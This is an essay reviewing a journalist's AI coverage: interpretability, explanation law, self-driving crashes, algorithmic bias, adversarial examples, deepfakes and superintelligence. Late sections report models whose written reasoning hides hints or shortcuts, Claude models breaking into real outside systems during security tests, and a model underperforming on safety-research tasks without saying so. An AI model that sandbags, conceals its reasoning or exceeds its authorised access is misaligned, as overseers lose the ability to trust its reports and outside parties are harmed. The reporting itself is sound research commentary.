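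Caruana advised against using the network, which had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody had noticed. Testing on more of the same records would not have exposed the error, because the asthma patients in those records had also received the extra care. London could reply that he wants evidence from actual use, as in a drug trial. Such evidence would expose the error, but patients might die first, whereas someone reading the rule could catch it before anyone was harmed.

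In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model that people could read:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fᵢ is a curve, learned from the data, that shows how one fact such as age raises or lowers the risk. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of facts, and β₀ is a constant. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, but doctors could now see that part of the model and remove or correct it without changing the rest. The model's AUC was 0.857, according to Sankaran (2024), slightly better than a random forest on the same patients.

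The computer scientist Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that all models used for high-stakes decisions should be ones people can understand directly. Rudin reasoned that if an explanation matched the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If an explanation is right for 90% of cases, it is wrong for the other 10%, and the user can't tell which. Rudin shows two heat maps of the same photograph of a husky, one for the answer "husky" and one for the answer "flute", and they look nearly identical.

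Rudin also calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. The pneumonia model supports her, as do many other cases where the data are a table of meaningful facts. Her claim is harder to defend for images. Her group has built image classifiers that explain an answer by showing similar parts of training pictures, but a deep network still measures the similarity. Nobody has a short, readable formula that steers a car from camera images. Deep Patient falls somewhere between these cases, and its developers didn't compare it with a model like Caruana's, so they haven't shown that it needs to be a black box.

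Other critics share Rudin's distrust of explanations added afterwards. Babic and Cohen (2024) argue that current methods often don't reveal the actual reasons for a decision and can't support judgements of blame, which makes them a poor basis for a legal duty. In Space Daily's *How to tell if artificial intelligence is working the way we want*, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT accepts that these methods can help engineers find bugs, but warns against using them to decide when to trust a model's advice. The husky experiment is consistent with both points, because the people who found the bug were trained to look for one.

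### What European law requires

Knight wrote that from the summer of 2018 the European Union "may require" companies to explain automated decisions. He was referring to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on May 25, 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in recital 71, which is part of the non-binding preamble.

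When Knight wrote, scholars were already arguing over whether the law would create a right to explanation. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman had said in 2016 that it would. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi answered that it gave people only a right to general information about how a system worked. Knight was therefore right to write "may". His examples were less apt, since choosing an advert or a song rarely has a legal or similarly significant effect.

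The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the matter on February 27, 2025. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court ruled that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but saying how far different personal data would have changed the result could be. A company can work that out even for a black box by changing the inputs and running the system again. If a company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a court or regulator, which decides what the customer may see.

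Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part a high-risk AI system played in a significant decision. In July 2026 an amendment postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, it will probably have little effect before those dates.

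### What researchers can see now

*Escaping AI's Magic Black Box* (American Scientist, late 2025) still compared chatbots to magic that grants a wish without explaining how, but by then researchers could follow some of the steps. For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built a more readable stand-in for parts of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced which features influenced which. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas, then produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". This experiment is better evidence than a heat map because the researchers predicted the effect of a change inside the model and then confirmed it.

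The same study found that a model made up an explanation for what it had done, as the split-brain patients had. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the size of the answer along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. The researchers also reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

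Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks a lot like the conversation Guestrin hoped for. But the written reasoning is not always an accurate record of how the model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%.

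Training can make the omissions worse. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

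## Self-driving cars, bias, weapons and faked media

In January 2019 MIT Technology Review published *Never mind killer robots*, in which Knight and his colleague Karen Hao listed six dangers they considered more real: crashes by self-driving cars, political bots, military AI, face recognition, faked media and discrimination by algorithms. Knight played down killer robots elsewhere too, along with superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than people at nearly everything.

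### Self-driving cars

In *Driverless Cars Are Further Away Than You Think* (October 22, 2013), Knight describes sitting at the wheel of a BMW prototype while it drove itself along a Bavarian motorway at about 120 km/h. Lasers and radar in the bumpers scanned the road for about 200 metres ahead and behind. The software scored each lane by the car's speed and the behaviour of nearby vehicles to determine when to overtake. Knight soon had to remind himself to pay attention. Then a small car swung in front, the BMW kept closing on it, and he hit the brakes with less than a second to spare. The BMW engineer with him admitted that the car's own braking "would've been close".

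Knight described practical obstacles, including the roughly $80,000 cost of the spinning laser scanner on Google's cars and two international treaties that required a driver to be in control at all times. He also described obstacles in the AI itself. John Leonard, who works on robot navigation at MIT, thought machines might still be decades behind people at predicting what would happen on a road.

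The most immediate obstacle was handing control back to the driver. Clifford Nass of Stanford told Knight that this might be the most dangerous moment. Werner Huber, who ran BMW's project, said a distracted driver could take up to seven seconds to return to the task. At 120 km/h, a car travels 233 metres in that time, which is beyond the range of the BMW's sensors.

In May 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove into a trailer that was turning across its path near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. Knight probably wrote MIT Technology Review's *Tesla Crash Will Shape the Future of Automated Cars*, which refers readers to the 2013 feature. It appeared on July 1, judging by the date that Scientific American's *Deadly Tesla Crash Exposes Confusion over Automated Driving* gives for the start of the federal investigation. (The article wrongly puts the crash in "last month".)

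Tesla pointed out that this was the first death in 130 million miles on Autopilot, compared with one per 94 million miles of ordinary driving. The article rightly calls this a coarse comparison, because drivers were meant to use Autopilot only on highways. A bigger problem is that one death is too few to give a reliable rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from one death per 23 million miles to one per 5 billion. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2017 that the driver had relied too heavily on Autopilot, and that Tesla's design had allowed him to.

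On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, became the first self-driving vehicle to kill a pedestrian. MIT Technology Review published Knight's *What Uber's fatal accident could mean for the autonomous-car industry* (2018) the next day. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, guessed that the sensors had missed the pedestrian or that "the algorithm didn't understand what it's seeing". Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University questioned whether safety drivers could stay alert through long hours of testing.

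Calo's second guess was right, and so was Kambhampati's worry. Federal investigators found that the sensors had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her and discarded its record of her movement each time, so it never predicted her path. The safety driver was looking at a phone. *Blind Spot*, a short item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the software as "programmed to ignore jaywalkers". That slightly overstates the flaw, because Uber's engineers had just not provided for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

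Knight's 2013 headline has proved accurate. In that article carmakers promised highway automation within a decade, and they barely delivered it. In 2022 Mercedes began selling a system in Germany that let drivers look away from the road, but only on motorways and at up to 60 km/h. Leonard did not expect to see driverless taxis in Manhattan in his lifetime, and that forecast looks much less accurate. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. By February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas. These did not yet include Manhattan, where Waymo had started testing with a person behind the wheel.

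Knight's main mistake was to look to German carmakers for the future of self-driving cars. He wrote that Google had "zero experience building cars" and that the established carmakers were more instructive. But Google's project, later named Waymo, was first to run driverless taxis, using the laser scanners and detailed maps that Leonard thought might never suit a commercial car. A taxi earns fares all day, which helps pay for expensive sensors, and its owner can restrict it to mapped streets.

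Knight also wrote that self-driving cars would have to be "both widespread and flawless" to change transport dramatically. A reader had already objected to this kind of standard in April 2013 on Slashdot, discussing an earlier article from the magazine, *Why Self-Driving Cars Are Still a Long Way Down the Road* (2013). The reader thought a driverless car only had to be better than the average driver. Waymo's cars seem to meet this lower standard. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury.

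### Biased algorithms

Three months after his feature on inscrutable AI, Knight wrote about systems that treat some groups of people unfairly. *Biased Algorithms Are Everywhere, and No One Seems to Care* (Knight, July 12, 2017) covered the launch of AI Now, a research initiative founded by Kate Crawford of Microsoft and Meredith Whittaker of Google. Crawford and Whittaker cited flawed systems for ranking teachers and language software with a gender bias. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, told Knight that algorithms replace human processes but are "not held to the same standards".

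These examples show that the problem was real, but not that it was everywhere. The best evidence for the claim that nobody cared was O'Neil's business, which audited algorithms for bias. "I have no clients right now," she told the magazine that summer, according to The Robot Report. But the initiative's two founders worked for large technology companies, so at least some people there cared.

Knight returned to the subject that October in *Forget Killer Robots*. John Giannandrea, then Google's head of AI, told reporters that "the real safety question" was biased data. Knight's main example was COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. He cited an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica that had found evidence of bias against minorities, but he gave none of its figures. ProPublica found that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did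 not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants.

The company behind COMPAS, Northpointe, replied that a high score meant about the same thing for both groups, since similar shares of the high-scoring black and white defendants did reoffend. Both sides had their sums right. An invented example shows how that can happen:

| | Group A | Group B |
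|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffend | 50 | 40 |
| Rated high risk | 50 | 40 |
| Rated high risk and reoffend | 30 | 24 |
| Rated high risk but don't reoffend | 20 | 16 |

A high-risk rating is correct 60% of the time in both groups, and the program catches 60% of the reoffenders in both. Yet it wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in group A who did not reoffend (40%) and only 16 of the 60 in group B (27%). The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2016 that some gap like this is unavoidable when the groups reoffend at different rates, unless the predictions are perfect.

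Giannandrea's remedy, looking for hidden biases in the training data, would therefore not have settled the COMPAS dispute. Better data might change the reoffending rates, which measure arrests and so depend on where the police look. But as long as the rates differ, someone has to decide which kind of fairness matters more. Knight overlooks this choice in his article and treats bias as a fault that engineers could find and remove.

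The complaint that nobody cared became outdated fairly quickly. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported that commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but for at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The companies responded by improving their software. Since July 2023 New York City has required employers who use automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit, the kind of work for which O'Neil had no clients.

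### Weapons

In *Military artificial intelligence can be easily and dangerously fooled* (October 21, 2019), Knight argued that armies were rushing to adopt deep learning while largely ignoring how easily an enemy could trick it. He opened with an example in which researchers at the Chinese company Tencent slightly altered the markings on a road, and a Tesla steered into the oncoming lane.

Such tricks rely on adversarial examples, the slightly altered inputs that Nielsen cited in 2016 as a reason for caution. An attacker can make one with the same calculus used to train a network, but adjusts the image instead of the weights to move the output towards a wrong answer.

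Knight wrote that the attacker alters "just a few pixels", but more often the attacker alters nearly all of them, each by too little to notice. Suppose a unit adds up 100,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. If every pixel changes by 0.01 in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.03. This is why networks can handle a grainy photograph and still fail on a carefully altered one.

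Early adversarial images often stopped working when the camera moved. Four researchers at MIT, Anish Athalye, Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and Kevin Kwok, solved this by designing a pattern for many views at once. They looked for the altered pattern x′ that made this quantity as large as possible:

E[log P(rifle | t(x′))] − λ E[d(t(x′), t(x))]

Here t is a random change of angle, distance or lighting, and E means the average over many such changes. The first term rewards patterns that the network classifies as a rifle. The second penalises visible differences d from the original pattern x, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. The researchers 3D-printed a turtle with the pattern on it. The network classified it as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and as a turtle in two. "It seems that we can trick them pretty easily," Athalye told Scientific American in *How to Hack an Intelligent Machine*.

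Knight also imagined tanks hidden from drones and missiles turned back on the army that fired them. These scenarios go far beyond what the MIT team did with a plastic turtle. The team had full access to the network it fooled, which an enemy rarely would. The researchers also fooled a Google vision service without such access, but they could send it as many test images as they liked. Cruder tricks may be more useful in war. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said the tyres that Russia had laid on its parked bombers made it hard for image-recognition software to identify the bombers as planes.

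Knight was also interested in whether AI researchers would work for the military. Michael Kanaan had led the Air Force's part in Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in aerial images. Google gave up its contract in 2018 after staff protests, and then pledged not to build AI for weapons. Kanaan thought it would be a big problem if the military couldn't work with the best researchers. Knight called the backlash understandable but suggested it might "miss the bigger picture". He later told the Carnegie Council that much of the reporting on Maven had been "very knee-jerk".

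Google dropped its pledge in February 2025, but the conflict has continued. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) that the two sides were still in court.

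### Deepfakes and GPT-2

A deepfake is a realistic fake video, image or recording made with deep learning. Knight made one for *Fake America great again* (August 2018), putting the face of Senator Ted Cruz on an actor miming to a Tina Turner song. He found it took very little skill.

Face-swapping programs of that period usually relied on autoencoders, the kind of network that Deep Patient used to compress hospital records. One encoder learns to compress pictures of both faces, and a separate decoder for each face learns to rebuild it. To make the swap, the program compresses a frame of the actor and rebuilds it with the senator's decoder, which produces the senator's face with the actor's expression.

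That November, MIT Technology Review Italia published an article by Knight on digital fakery at the White House. It was presumably about a clip of the CNN reporter Jim Acosta that the president's press secretary had shared two days earlier. The clip seemed to have been sped up to make an arm movement look aggressive, which didn't require AI. Knight wrote four more articles on deepfakes or automated fake news in August and September 2019, according to his staff page at MIT Technology Review. In one, he warned that Facebook, Google and Twitter weren't prepared for presidential deepfakes.

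In February 2019, Knight reported on GPT-2 in *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news*. OpenAI had trained the network to predict the next word in text from about 8 million web pages. The company withheld the full version at first for fear of misuse. Jack Clark, its policy director, told Knight that such technology could be useful for propaganda within a year or two. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

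The warnings were right about the technology. The winning program in Facebook's deepfake detection contest was correct on only about 65% of new videos, and anyone with a chatbot can now produce convincing text. But the political effects have been smaller than Knight's headlines implied. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found that half of the cases were not meant to deceive, and that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns from using its models, and that none of the campaigns had gained much of an audience.

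Deepfakes have done more harm to private people and companies. In 2019 the security firm Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, and 96% were pornography made without the subject's consent. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup paid about $25 million after a video call with faked colleagues. The EU AI Act's ban on nudification apps, which starts applying in December 2026, is one of the first laws aimed at nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, the most common abuse.

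### Superintelligence

Knight seems to have written little about superintelligence in these years. In his October 2017 article he called Giannandrea "a voice of reason" among "more fanciful warnings", such as Elon Musk's warning that AI could cause a third world war. Giannandrea saw "no technological basis" for thinking that superintelligence was imminent. Knight might have pointed out that Giannandrea, as a Google executive, had an interest in saying so. Knight did qualify his own view that bias mattered more than killer robots, adding "at least for now".

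Others at the magazine wrote about the subject more directly. In April 2015 it reported that technology companies were starting to listen to Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had made worry about superintelligent AI respectable (Siegel, 2015, *Oxford Prof. Nick Bostrom wants companies like Google and Facebook to help*). In September 2016 it ran an article by Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI, under a headline denying that experts saw superintelligence as a threat. Etzioni had asked fellows of the main American AI society when they expected superintelligence. Of the 80 who answered, 67.5% said in more than 25 years and 25% said never.

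Allan Dafoe, then at Yale, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley replied that November that Etzioni had asked the wrong question, because someone can think a danger is more than 25 years away and still want to prepare for it. They also cited an earlier survey of leading researchers, more than half of whom saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity. Their reasoning was better than Etzioni's, whatever the merits of the surveys. The forecasts in Etzioni's survey can't be confirmed until 2041, but they look too confident after ten years in which AI has gone from Go to the Riemann hypothesis.

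Such fears were a minority theme in the press. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz had people rate paragraphs about AI from 30 years of the New York Times. Optimistic coverage outnumbered pessimistic coverage by roughly two or three to one throughout that period. Worries about losing control of AI had grown in recent years, but so had hopes for its use in health care. Knight was therefore pushing back against a few loud voices more than against most coverage.

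In October 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared, Knight told the Carnegie Council that people who worried about bias and misinformation were "suddenly being pushed aside" by people talking about long-term risks. The British government was about to hold a summit largely about those risks, and he feared that people would neglect the harms companies could be held to account for now. Sarah Myers West makes a similar case in the AI Now Institute's *OpenAI's chief scientist helped to create ChatGPT while worrying about AI safety*, saying that a focus on future systems "puts intervention way off on the horizon".

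Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about it but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more. The experiments measured public opinion, but Knight was talking mostly about governments. The European Union passed its AI Act the year after the summit, with rules on hiring and credit, but has since postponed many of them.

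A stronger objection is that the line between near and distant risks has blurred. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation and discounted evidence that they weren't. A company can be held to account for such harm today, but the incidents are also a small example of what people who worry about superintelligence have in mind.

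In an October 2026 review, METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, tentatively agreed with Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low. METR based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on their training or safeguards. If METR is right, the risk will grow as models improve unless the safeguards improve too. This doesn't show that extinction is likely, but it makes long-term risk hard to dismiss as a distraction.

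Knight was less dismissive in 2023 than his complaint suggests. He had a hunch that human-level AI would take much longer than enthusiasts claimed, though he "would not bet on that". Events since then have made his hunch less plausible. He also wanted closer study of how models misbehave, including whether they deceive people. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) is the kind of work he was asking for. The company's GPT-6 Astra model completed about 16% of the graded items when researchers presented coding tasks as capabilities work, but about 10% when they presented matched tasks as safety research. Its output did not mention that it was holding back.

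### The move to Wired

Knight probably moved to Wired in September or early October 2019. Talking Biz News reported that Wired had hired him to cover AI and that he would start the following week, but the notice is undated. His staff page at MIT Technology Review lists an article on September 5 and then nothing until the one on military AI, on October 21. According to a note at the end of that article, he was "until recently" the magazine's senior editor for AI and "now works at Wired". He most likely finished the article before he left, and the magazine published it afterwards.
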